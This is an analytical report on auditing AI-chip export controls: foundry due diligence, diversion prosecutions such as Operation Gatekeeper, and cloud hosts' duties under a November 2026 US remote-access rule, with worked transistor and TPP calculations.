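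A chip manufacturer may not know who ends up with its chips. In 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart, found silicon made by TSMC in an AI processor sold by the Chinese company Huawei, although American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Reuters reported that the matching order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Allen (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cited government officials who put the number of these pieces of silicon at more than two million.

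The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) explains why a foundry can fail to notice that a chip it makes is powerful enough to fall under export controls. A designer who wants to evade the controls may lie about the chip's performance. The foundry's contract may forbid it to study the design file, and even if it does study the file, performance can be hard to judge. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may not know what the finished product contains.

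A small design company in Singapore could order dies, the individual pieces of silicon on a wafer, from a foundry and describe them as parts for network equipment. If each die measured 250 square millimetres and held about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, it would have roughly 25 billion transistors. Under earlier American guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. This order would not have triggered the warning, but a packaging firm could later put two of the dies in one package, add the memory, and produce something close to an AI chip.

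A foundry knows for certain which manufacturing process it used and how large the die is. The packaging firm knows how many dies went into the package and whether there is memory beside them. BIS built its rule on these facts because the designer can't easily misstate them.

### The presumption of January 2025

When a foundry or packaging firm wants to export a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with a newer, three-dimensional transistor design, the rule presumes that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. Unless the company can overcome this presumption, it must meet every requirement that applies to such chips, including the need for a licence.

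It can do so in three ways. One depends on the designer and the other two on the finished package:

- The designer is "approved", meaning that American officials have vetted it and put it on a list, or "authorised", a lighter status described below.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
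- A packaging firm on a second approved list makes the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results. For the Singapore order, a package with one die comes to 25 billion transistors and passes, but a package with two comes to 50 billion and fails, whatever the designer says it is for.

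The first lists named 33 approved chip designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent company Alphabet, and 24 approved packaging firms. To choose them, officials considered each company's export record, ownership, headquarters location and ability to guard against diversion. Officials can suspend or remove a listed company, and the company must report any important change.

Authorised status is for designers that officials haven't vetted but consider a lower risk because of where they are based. The designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that largely cooperate with the United States on export controls, and its ultimate parent can't be in China or another embargoed country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry information about itself. Every quarter, the foundry reports to BIS the designer's name and address, the products and quantities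 it bought, and a completed customer-vetting form. The form covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether anyone involved appears on a government screening list, and whether anything is odd, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. If the foundry can't resolve a worrying answer, it must investigate before going ahead.

This lighter status is temporary. After a cut-off date, only designers that have applied for full approval can hold it, and only for 180 days after applying. The date was 13 April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications.

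### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exits

The two attestations about the package rest on the assumption that a chip with few transistors is harmless whoever designed it. In November 2026, BIS dropped that assumption for designers in many countries. According to the National Law Review, a foundry or packaging firm can no longer use either attestation if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil, or one of the country groups that BIS treats as higher-risk, which include China. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorised.

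According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), when a designer in one of those places has neither status, the presumption applies to all its logic chips in the advanced category, and the foundry needs a licence to ship them anywhere in the world. The table compares the two rules.

| Who designed the chip | January 2025 rule | After November 2026 |
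|---|---|---|
| An approved designer | Presumption overcome | No change |
| An authorised designer | Presumption overcome, with quarterly reports | No change, but the status becomes temporary after 31 December |
| Neither, with a location or parent in a listed country | Could pass on the transistor count | Licence needed for any destination |
| Neither, with no such link | Could pass on the transistor count | Can still pass on the count |

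Our Singapore company now fails even with one die per package. It is also ineligible for authorised status because of where it is headquartered, so it needs full approval or a licence for the shipment. The rule tests location and parent separately, so National Law Review advises foundries to screen their existing design customers again on both. A Californian designer with a Singaporean parent fails the parent test, and the Singaporean subsidiary of a Californian company fails the location test. These details may change because BIS is accepting comments on the rule into January 2027.

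### What the check can catch

The check is well suited to catching orders like the one that reached TSMC in 2024, in which a little-known designer has ordinary-looking chips made for somebody else. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry can no longer rely on such a customer's description of its product. The foundry needs a designer that officials have vetted or at least have information about, or a packaging firm that will vouch for the finished chip's transistor count. The November rule removes the packaging option for many of the places where a front company would be most convenient.

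A careful front company can still get past the foundry's checks. It could set up in a country whose designers may pass on the transistor count, keep its orders below the limit and hide its owner. It could also seek authorised status with false answers on the vetting form, since the foundry can screen only the names it receives. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Somebody has to pay for the wafers, so an auditor with access to payment records would have a better chance of finding the owner than the foundry's sales staff.

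The check also can't catch chips that are diverted after an honest designer sells them. If Nvidia orders chips from TSMC, its approved status overcomes the presumption, and the foundry doesn't have to file the quarterly reports. That is sensible, since nobody suspects Nvidia of disguising its identity. But at the foundry, chips that will later be diverted look the same as any others. Suppose that, of 1,000 advanced chips in prohibited hands, 300 came from disguised foundry orders and 700 were diverted after an ordinary sale. A perfect foundry audit would catch at most 300. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they probably shift whenever one route becomes harder.

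The presumption applies mainly when a foundry exports a bare chip to a designer or packaging firm. Complete servers and many finished computing products fall under other categories of the control list, which the presumption does not cover. So we could not tell from the 200 servers in Malaysia whether the foundry had met its obligations.

### Whether to audit the chip makers

One reason to audit foundries is that there are few of them. TSMC dominates the market, and a customer it turns away has few alternatives. China's own foundries are one, but they lag behind. BIS used similar reasoning when it put the reporting duty on foundries, noting that few of them can make these chips and that they can help verify the much larger number of designers and packaging firms they deal with.

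Their records are good, too. A foundry tracks its wafers closely because each one is valuable, and this lets an auditor check totals as a smelter's assessor does. If 1,000 wafers should yield 60 large dies each and 70 per cent of them work, the foundry has 42,000 good dies. A packaging firm that accounts for only 40,000 has 2,000 to explain. (Real yields vary from batch to batch, so a small gap would mean little.)

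An auditor can test the transistor estimate without opening a design file, because the estimate needs only the process, the area of the die and the contents of the package. The audit therefore need not expose the circuits, which a designer has good reason to keep from outsiders and which its contract may keep even from the foundry's own staff. But any threshold that ignores the design is crude, and will stop some harmless chips and may pass a few harmful ones. Some laptop processors have more than 30 billion transistors and are no use for training large AI models, while BIS found that chips below its earlier warning level of 50 billion could already exceed the performance limit.

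The burden on lawful designers is harder to dismiss. In January 2025, BIS expected its rule to produce 375 extra licence applications a year, plus 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, which seems optimistic for paperwork that includes vetting a customer's ownership and the other parties to its orders. The November rule adds to the work. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorised, and the firm expects immediate disruption for any that officials haven't already approved. A start-up in Tel Aviv or Singapore may have to wait for officials while large American competitors already on the list order as usual. An audit could measure that disadvantage, though not remove it, by recording how long lawful orders wait and how many the foundry turns away because vetting them costs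 more than they earn.

On balance, foundries and packaging firms are worth auditing, but only to check whose chips they are making. The auditor should leave most orders from approved designers alone and concentrate on the ones that passed because of an attestation or a newly completed form. For a sample of these, the auditor can recalculate the transistor count, compare it with the packaging firm's records, and trace the payments to find out who owns the designer. If the foundry resolved a warning sign, the file should contain evidence beyond the customer's assurance. This work would take a few weeks at a handful of companies, and it would make it much less likely that a disguised order like the one in 2024 would grow to two million dies.

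## Should an audit follow chips through resellers and first buyers?

A foundry can check whose chips it is making, but it can't see where an honest designer's chips go after they're sold. The seller's records usually end with the first buyer. Two American prosecutions and one unfinished investigation show why an auditor might want to go further. In each, the suspicion is about what the buyer did with the chips or who was really buying them.

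### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 American prosecutors announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling that October. From October 2024 to May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI chips, falsifying shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hao Global and its owner received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to help fund the scheme.

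The guilty pleas settle that part of the case, but prosecutors' claims against two other men were still allegations when the case was announced. The complaint against one, the owner of a New York technology company, alleges that his associates obtained chips through intermediaries and straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else. These buyers allegedly claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where no licence was needed. According to the complaint, workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

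An auditor who examined only the seller would probably have found nothing wrong. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, and the seller's file would have shown an American customer, an American delivery address and a paid invoice. The records of the first buyer, Hao Global, would have been far more useful. Its bank statements showed money arriving from China, which is hard to explain if its customers are American. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, enough to fill more than 600 eight-chip servers. A trading company that owned that many would need to show where they were.

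### The 2026 server case

The second case is larger, and the alleged fraud began inside the company selling the servers. Fortune (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested a co-founder of Supermicro, the Californian server maker. The indictment charges him, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. Supermicro says the indictment does not name the company. The charges remain unproven in court, so the details of the scheme that follow are allegations.

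According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the co-founder and the manager directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers, supposedly for that company's own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The defendants and the buyer's executives produced false records naming the buyer as the end user so that the orders would pass the manufacturer's internal approval. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants staged inspections to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff and the Commerce Department.

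If the allegations are true, an auditor checking the seller's files would have found an approved customer, a documented end use and perhaps a satisfactory site visit. The people explaining those files might have arranged the fraud themselves.

The buyer would have found it much harder to fake a working business on that scale. If each server cost $300,000 and drew 10 kilowatts when busy, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, drawing about 83 megawatts in total. An auditor could ask to see the electricity bills, the leases and the income from customers. If the buyer said the servers were in storage, it would have to explain why it was letting such expensive equipment age unused.

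### Megaspeed

The third case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore that was both a buyer of chips and a host. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of publishing a statement about their unfinished investigation of the company. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the statement's timeline:

| Date | What the departments say happened |
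|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opened an inquiry after its monitoring found suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | US agents and Singaporean police checked Megaspeed's site in person and interviewed its chief executive |
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| Later | Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation |

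The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed, and the statement doesn't identify the chips or regulations at issue. Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that Singapore's own investigation continues and that Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful.

Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays a *New York Times* investigation, which found that Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. An auditor could test the re-export allegation by checking whether the machines are where they should be, but that check wouldn't detect Chinese customers using them remotely, which would need different evidence.

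Nvidia's no-sell decision also shows how little one seller can do alone. A company on the US government's Entity List needs a licence to receive American technology from anyone, whereas a no-sell list is one company's own policy. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations claims Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's decision, and that he asked whether the ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries. RedState is a partisan site, and neither department has confirmed the claim, but an auditor could test it quite easily by checking Nvidia's ledger for direct sales to the subsidiaries and its distributors' ledgers for indirect ones.

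The request for indirect sales records in May 2025 came about a year after the inquiry opened. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that the Commerce Department had delayed restricting Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. Investigators may have had good reasons to wait, such as to avoid alerting the company. An audit that collected distributors' sales records every year would already have them when a suspicion arose.

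### Checking on chips after the sale

Government agents, the seller and software on the machines can each provide evidence about where chips are after delivery, but all three depend on the buyer's cooperation.

US officials doing end-use checks have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's consent. They visited Megaspeed with local police. In the early 2020s, BIS had roughly ten export control officers stationed abroad and completed a little over a thousand checks a year, covering all kinds of controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. If 100 checks a year went to AI servers and there were 2,000 foreign buyers, a buyer could expect a visit once every 20 years unless something made it look suspicious.

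Nvidia also visits some customers after shipping chips to them. It knows its own products better than an official does, but it earns money from the customer it is inspecting, and its contract may give it no right to enter a later buyer's premises. A company's checks may also come too late. If prosecutors in the server case are right, the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025 took place months after servers had gone to China.

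Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software monitors chips from inside the data centre and reports their condition and location. Nvidia first made the software optional, but since late November 2026 it has required specialised cloud providers based outside the United States to use it. The requirement does not cover large general-purpose clouds or American providers.

Software can estimate a chip's location by timing how quickly it responds to a computer whose position is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away, because a response from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.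 A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay a signal from a nearby chip.

| Check | What a good result supports | Who controls the evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | The goods appeared to be on site that day | The buyer prepares the site, and officials keep the findings | Anything moved before or after the visit, and remote users |
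| Nvidia's visit | The same | The buyer, and a seller that wants further orders | The same, plus later buyers who owe Nvidia no access |
| Location software | A running chip is probably near its declared place | The operator runs the software, and Nvidia receives the data | Chips that are switched off or offline, and remote users |

The software keeps working after the inspectors leave. Nvidia can also compare the chips that report with the chips it sold to find those that don't report. A gap is only a reason to investigate, because honest operators keep spares and repair broken machines. The software would have done little to catch the straw purchasers alleged in Gatekeeper, because they posed as the kind of customers who, even now, don't have to use it.

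None of these checks identifies remote users, which is a job for the host's checks on its tenants.

### Choosing which machines to look for

Auditors visiting a first buyer are more likely to discover missing servers if they draw their sample from the distributor's sales ledger than from the machines on site. Suppose the Malaysian data centre has secretly sent 60 of its 200 servers to China. If the auditor picks ten machines from the racks and finds an invoice for each, the audit will find no fault, because the missing machines aren't there. If the auditor instead picks ten serial numbers at random from the ledger and asks to see those machines, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one will be missing.

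Small diversions are harder to find this way. If only five servers have been diverted, a sample of ten serial numbers will include at least one of them about 23 per cent of the time. The method also works only if the auditor can establish each machine's identity, preferably while it is running.

The auditor's right of access usually comes from a contract, so when chips are resold, each reseller has to put the same right into its contract with the next buyer. If nine in ten resellers do so, an auditor can follow about 73 per cent of chips through three resales. The rest aren't necessarily smuggled, but the auditor should report how many there were and the last reseller it could trace each one to.

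Investigators in these cases had advantages that no auditor would have. Prosecutors in the server case describe encrypted messages and surveillance footage, which a private auditor cannot get by asking. An audit of resellers will therefore catch fewer determined conspiracies than a criminal investigation. It can still reject simple cover stories, such as a trading company with no data centre, no customers and foreign funding claiming to buy hundreds of servers for "its own use".

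### Rules that now reach the intermediaries

For years, an exporter could look mainly at the country it was shipping to. American rules now also depend on who owns the buyer and who the buyer is purchasing for.

In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on ultimate parents, the companies at the top of a chain of ownership. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer is, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The requirement covers a distributor in Singapore, for example, if its Malaysian holding company belongs to a company in Beijing. BIS said that this had been the law since November 2023. There was some room for confusion, because in January 2025 BIS moved part of the requirement into a wider set of rules, which it then decided not to enforce.

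Ownership also matters for Megaspeed. Shilov reports that the company began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud company, while Nvidia denies that Megaspeed has ties to China. An auditor would need the share register for each date of sale, because a company can change owners without changing its name.

The preamble to the November 2026 rule goes further. Holland & Knight explain that BIS reads the existing control as covering sales on behalf of a Chinese company as well as sales to one. So a wholly Malaysian firm needs a licence if a Chinese company is the indirect purchaser or will remotely use more than half of the computing power. On paper, at least, a straw purchaser can no longer claim that the control doesn't cover its purchases. BIS added that the control had always been this broad and that companies in breach should report themselves. A distributor that read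 the rule more narrowly in good faith may therefore have several years of sales to report.

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. It decides each application individually, based partly on how well the country enforces its own export controls. Our Malaysian data centre would therefore need its own licence to resell some of its 200 servers to another company in Malaysia. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the US government can extend the requirement to more countries. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

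The main exception is for recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. If the Malaysian data centre belonged to an American cloud company, the exporter could ship without a licence but would have to report to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, and the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. That list does not include serial numbers, so an auditor could use the reports to check that 200 servers went to the right company but would need the seller's ledger to identify the individual servers.

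Holland & Knight say that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. A&O Shearman attribute this exception to a July 2026 rule that gave the country more favourable terms, and report that BIS will presume in favour of granting any licences still needed. These controls therefore depend on how carefully officials vet the preapproved companies, which an auditor can't see from a seller's records.

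### Selling to China openly

In January 2026 BIS made it easier to get a licence to export some chips from the United States to users in China or Macau. For chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, it now considers applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them (Federal Register, 2026). It still presumes refusal for a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country such as Malaysia.

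Some of the conditions concern supply. For example, total sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of the computing power that the same chip has supplied to customers in the United States. Others require the exporter to learn about the buyer:

- The exporter must confirm that the chips aren't for military use and that no prohibited party will have remote access to them.
- It must obtain the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and pass them to BIS, along with a description of the site's physical security.
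- It must list any intended remote users in China and seven other countries, or with a parent company there.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that it will not transfer models trained on the chips to users the licence doesn't cover.

An American laboratory with no financial stake in any party to the deal must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. This is a good way to check the exporter's claims about the chips' power, but the exporter's information about users and security comes largely from the buyer. The laboratory doesn't check that information, even though the buyer has more to hide there than in the chips' performance, which is easy to test. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by methods it considers appropriate.

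An auditor can compare a list of remote users with the data centre's later accounts. There may have been little to compare at first. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

### What it costs honest distributors

BIS expected the January rule to add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of work a year, or about 17 minutes per application. An exporter probably could not collect a Chinese data centre's user list, security arrangements and customer procedures in that time.

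For distributors, much of the extra work will come from suppliers. Diaz Trade Law, the firm that wrote Legal 500's account of Megaspeed, expects suppliers to ask distributors and resellers for more documents about end users, and to want them faster. It also warns that a supplier can cut off a customer without any government listing or public notice. The firm sells advice on these problems, but the second risk is serious because a small distributor put on a no-sell list by mistake could lose its business without seeing the evidence. Auditors should therefore check how a supplier's customers can challenge a decision.

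Visiting a buyer adds proportionally more to the cost of a small order. If a visit costs $20,000 and a server $300,000, the visit adds about 0.03 per cent to the price of 200 servers but nearly 7 per cent to the price of one. If auditors visited only large buyers, however, smugglers would split their orders among straw purchasers, much as clothing factories passed work to workshops that inspectors never saw. A seller can reduce this risk by combining orders that share an owner, an address or a source of payment before deciding which count as small. The auditor can then visit a few of the remaining small buyers at random.

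Delay can cost more than inspection. If servers are useful for five years, a three-month wait for a licence uses up a twentieth of that time, worth about $3 million on an order of 200 servers. Checking after delivery avoids most of that cost, but by then a dishonest buyer may have sent the servers abroad, and discovering this would not recover them. It makes sense to reserve the long wait for buyers whose ownership or funding is unclear, and to let established buyers have their servers at once if they agree to later visits.

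On this evidence, an audit that ends at the seller's invoice leaves out the records most likely to reveal a false sale. The audit should cover large first buyers and a random sample of smaller ones, and follow the sampled serial numbers through any resale. Auditing every reseller would cost far more and might still miss new ones. The auditor should prioritize bank records and electricity bills over another end-user certificate, because a year of dealings with a bank and a power company is harder to fake than a signed certificate.

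## What should an audit ask of the hosts that rent out computing power?

An audit of a host should establish who its customers are and how much computing power they can use, and should check both against records that the customers did not write. The host opens an account for each customer, assigns the chips and sends the bills, so its records might show who is using the 200 servers in Malaysia, which a count of the servers doesn't show.

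### What a host can see without reading its customers' data

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that hosts should act as regulatory intermediaries, private companies that help a government apply its rules to others. Airlines already do this when they keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding to people who break certain rules, and banks do much the same for money. The paper gives hosts four functions:

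- Security: protecting the AI models and data on their machines from theft and attack.
- Record keeping: noting, at a high level, which customers used how much computing power.
- Verification: checking who the customers are and whether certain claims about their work are true.
- Enforcement: restricting or cutting off customers that break the rules.

Records and verification matter most to an auditor looking for our prohibited customer, since a host can't cut off a company it hasn't identified.

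Hosts already collect some of the evidence. According to Heim and colleagues, they have at least billing information and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. A host can work out from its invoices that a customer renting 500 chips for 30 days can use up to 360,000 chip-hours. Technical data can also suggest the type of work. Training a large model usually keeps many chips busy together for days or weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's workload rises and falls with the number of people using it. Heim and colleagues conclude that a host could probably tell training from other work, and measure how much computing the training used, without opening a customer's files.

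The host could not learn what data went into a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually provide some of this information. The hardware would hide the customer's work even from the host, but could produce proof of what had run. This needs more research, as does detecting a customer who deliberately disguises a training run as ordinary use.

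For export controls, ownership is a bigger gap. A host might see from its logs that an account trained a model on 400 chips for three weeks, but it can't tell from the pattern of work who owns the company behind the account. Checking the company's registration ties its name to an address, but the people logging in may work for somebody else.

Heim and colleagues were concerned with a different danger and wanted to watch the few customers, of any nationality, who were building the most powerful models with workloads costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Their main legal example was a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Under that order, the United States had begun to make hosts identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The American rule of November 2026 is an export control that depends on who the customer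 is and applies to much smaller rentals.

### What the American rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it, according to both Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight. (Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* put the start 90 days later, but that is the deadline for some existing hosts to obtain a licence.)

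Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender knows that the data centre provides or will provide access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies from restricted countries. The total can come from one data centre or several linked ones.

TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. BIS did not say how much hardware its threshold represents, but an article on the rule in National Law Review (2026) did. The last column below applies the article's figures to the 50 servers that the Malaysian host rented to its reseller, assuming eight chips in each.

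| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Aggregate TPP of 50 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 6,332,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 8,367,600 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 14,400,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 21,600,000 |

A host could therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing tenant newer machines. TPP measures speed, so the threshold appears to limit the capacity a customer can use at once, regardless of its total use over time. A Chinese company renting 700 H200s for a year would stay below the threshold, while one renting 800 for a week would exceed it, even though the first could do about 45 times as much computing.

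Covered customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A&O Shearman note that Hong Kong counts as part of China. Holland & Knight explain that a host also gives a covered company access indirectly if it rents to a company from elsewhere that trains AI models for the covered company, helps to train them, or supplies it with models. So renting chips to a Malaysian start-up that uses them to train a model and sells it to a bank in Shanghai would seem to count.

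"Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability. To show that it lacks knowledge, a seller needs enough information about the host's customer checks to satisfy BIS, and those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the host's customers. If the host withholds this information or can't provide it, there is a presumption against the seller unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. A host that doesn't provide the information can therefore lose a delivery even if none of its customers has done anything wrong.

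The control also applies after delivery. If a host bought its chips lawfully and later gives covered companies access above the threshold, BIS counts the change of use as a transfer that needs authorisation, although no chip has moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to a host that had no part in importing the hardware, and the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. For new sales, the seller must warn the recipient about such changes, according to National Law Review.

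Hosts that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying by then is not enough, and that the rule does not expressly define "significant volume".

### Due diligence without an independent check

None of this is an independent audit, since the host and the seller both earn more if the answers are satisfactory.

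American banks have a stricter duty. According to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, a bank's anti-money-laundering programme must include independent testing of the bank's own compliance, as well as customer checks and transaction monitoring. The order penalises Bank of America, which admitted breaking these rules, so a duty to test does not guarantee compliance. But a host that never tests its checks will find it harder to tell when they are failing.

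The same order describes a closer parallel to compute resellers: accounts that American banks keep for foreign banks. Money belonging to the foreign bank's customers can pass through such an account. The American bank must assess the money-laundering risk of each account and examine some more closely. A host could likewise assess the risk of each reseller and look more closely at those that won't name their customers.

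### A host with 2,000 chips

Suppose a foreign host has 2,000 H200 chips in one data centre. It rents 500 directly to a company with a Chinese parent and 300 to a reseller, which passes them all to another company with a Chinese parent. The other 1,200 go to customers with no link to a restricted country.

| What the host counts | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its direct Chinese-owned tenant | 500 | 7,916,000 | No |
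| The reseller's customer | 300 | 4,749,600 | No |
| Both | 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes |

A host that screens only the companies it bills will count 7,916,000 and tell its supplier that the sale needs no licence. It may do this in good faith, because the reseller's owners and address could all be Singaporean.

The combined total is only 43 chips above 757, the highest number that stays within the threshold, so the result depends on how the reseller divides its chips. If it gave 257 to the Chinese-owned company and 43 to a local university, the host would be just within the threshold, and one more chip for the Chinese-owned company would put it over. The host's own accounts show only that the reseller has 300 chips, so an auditor needs the reseller's allocation records.

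The presumption about silence discourages the host from admitting that it doesn't know whom the reseller serves. That admission may raise a red flag that stops the sale, while repeating a false assurance that the reseller's customers are all Singaporean may not. An honest host could assume that every unidentified user is covered and limit the reseller to 257 chips, which would keep even the worst case at 11,984,824. An auditor can verify such a cap without knowing the customers' names.

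All of this assumes that the host must count the two Chinese-owned companies together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the rule doesn't clearly resolve this. WilmerHale describe the count as covering the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which suggests one total. If each company had its own allowance, the host would need no licence under this section and could rent 700 chips to each, or 22 million TPP altogether. Until BIS settles the question, an auditor should report both the combined figure and the largest single customer's figure, and ask whether the customers share a parent company.

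This host would pass two other tests. The two Chinese-owned companies together have 40 per cent of its computing power, which is below the 50 per cent mark in the older control on sales on behalf of Chinese companies. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. If every chip earns the same rent, this host earns 60 per cent elsewhere, or 75 per cent if it books the reseller's payments as Singaporean. A revenue share is a poor measure of the amount of computing power, because a host with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies and still comply. Nvidia's limit does restrain small hosts that serve mainly Chinese customers, which the 12 million threshold can miss.

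### The same chips at two sites

Now suppose that the host divides the rented chips equally between two data centres, 50 kilometres apart.

| | Site A | Site B | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tenant | 3,958,000 | 3,958,000 | 7,916,000 |
| Reseller's customer | 2,374,800 | 2,374,800 | 4,749,600 |
| Total TPP | 6,332,800 | 6,332,800 | 12,665,600 |

An auditor whose scope is "Site A" could count every chip and correctly identify every user, including the reseller's customer, and still find the site at little more than half the threshold. An auditor at Site B would find the same. Both reports would be accurate about their sites but would miss that the host exceeds the threshold when the two sites are combined.

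The rule deals with this by counting linked data centres together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If the two sites share only an owner, they may not be linked, and the host may not need a licence. The two Chinese-owned companies would have the same number of chips as before but would find it harder to use them all for one task.

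A host near the threshold has an obvious reason to describe its sites as separate, but the auditor can compare that description with how the machines work. If a tenant logs in once and the same software sends its jobs to whichever site is free, the sites are operating together, even if the organisation chart lists them separately. The auditor should also find out what the traffic between sites carries, since any company with two offices has some traffic between them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise companies to document how they applied the definition, and the auditor can test that reasoning.

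### Testing the host's records

An auditor can check whether a host's customer list is complete by comparing it with records of what the machines did. Suppose a host has 2,000 chips, which can supply 1,440,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its job-scheduling software recorded 1,200,000 busy chip-hours and its invoices account for 1,000,000, somebody used the other 200,000 without being billed. The host may answer that its own staff did. Heim and colleagues don't want AI companies to escape oversight by classing their use as internal, and an auditor should likewise ask for the names and projects behind internal accounts.

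A monthly average can hide a breach that daily logs would reveal. If covered companies rented 800 chips from a host for ten days and 500 for the next 20, the monthly average would be 600 chips, or about 9.5 million TPP, even though the host was over the threshold for the first ten days.

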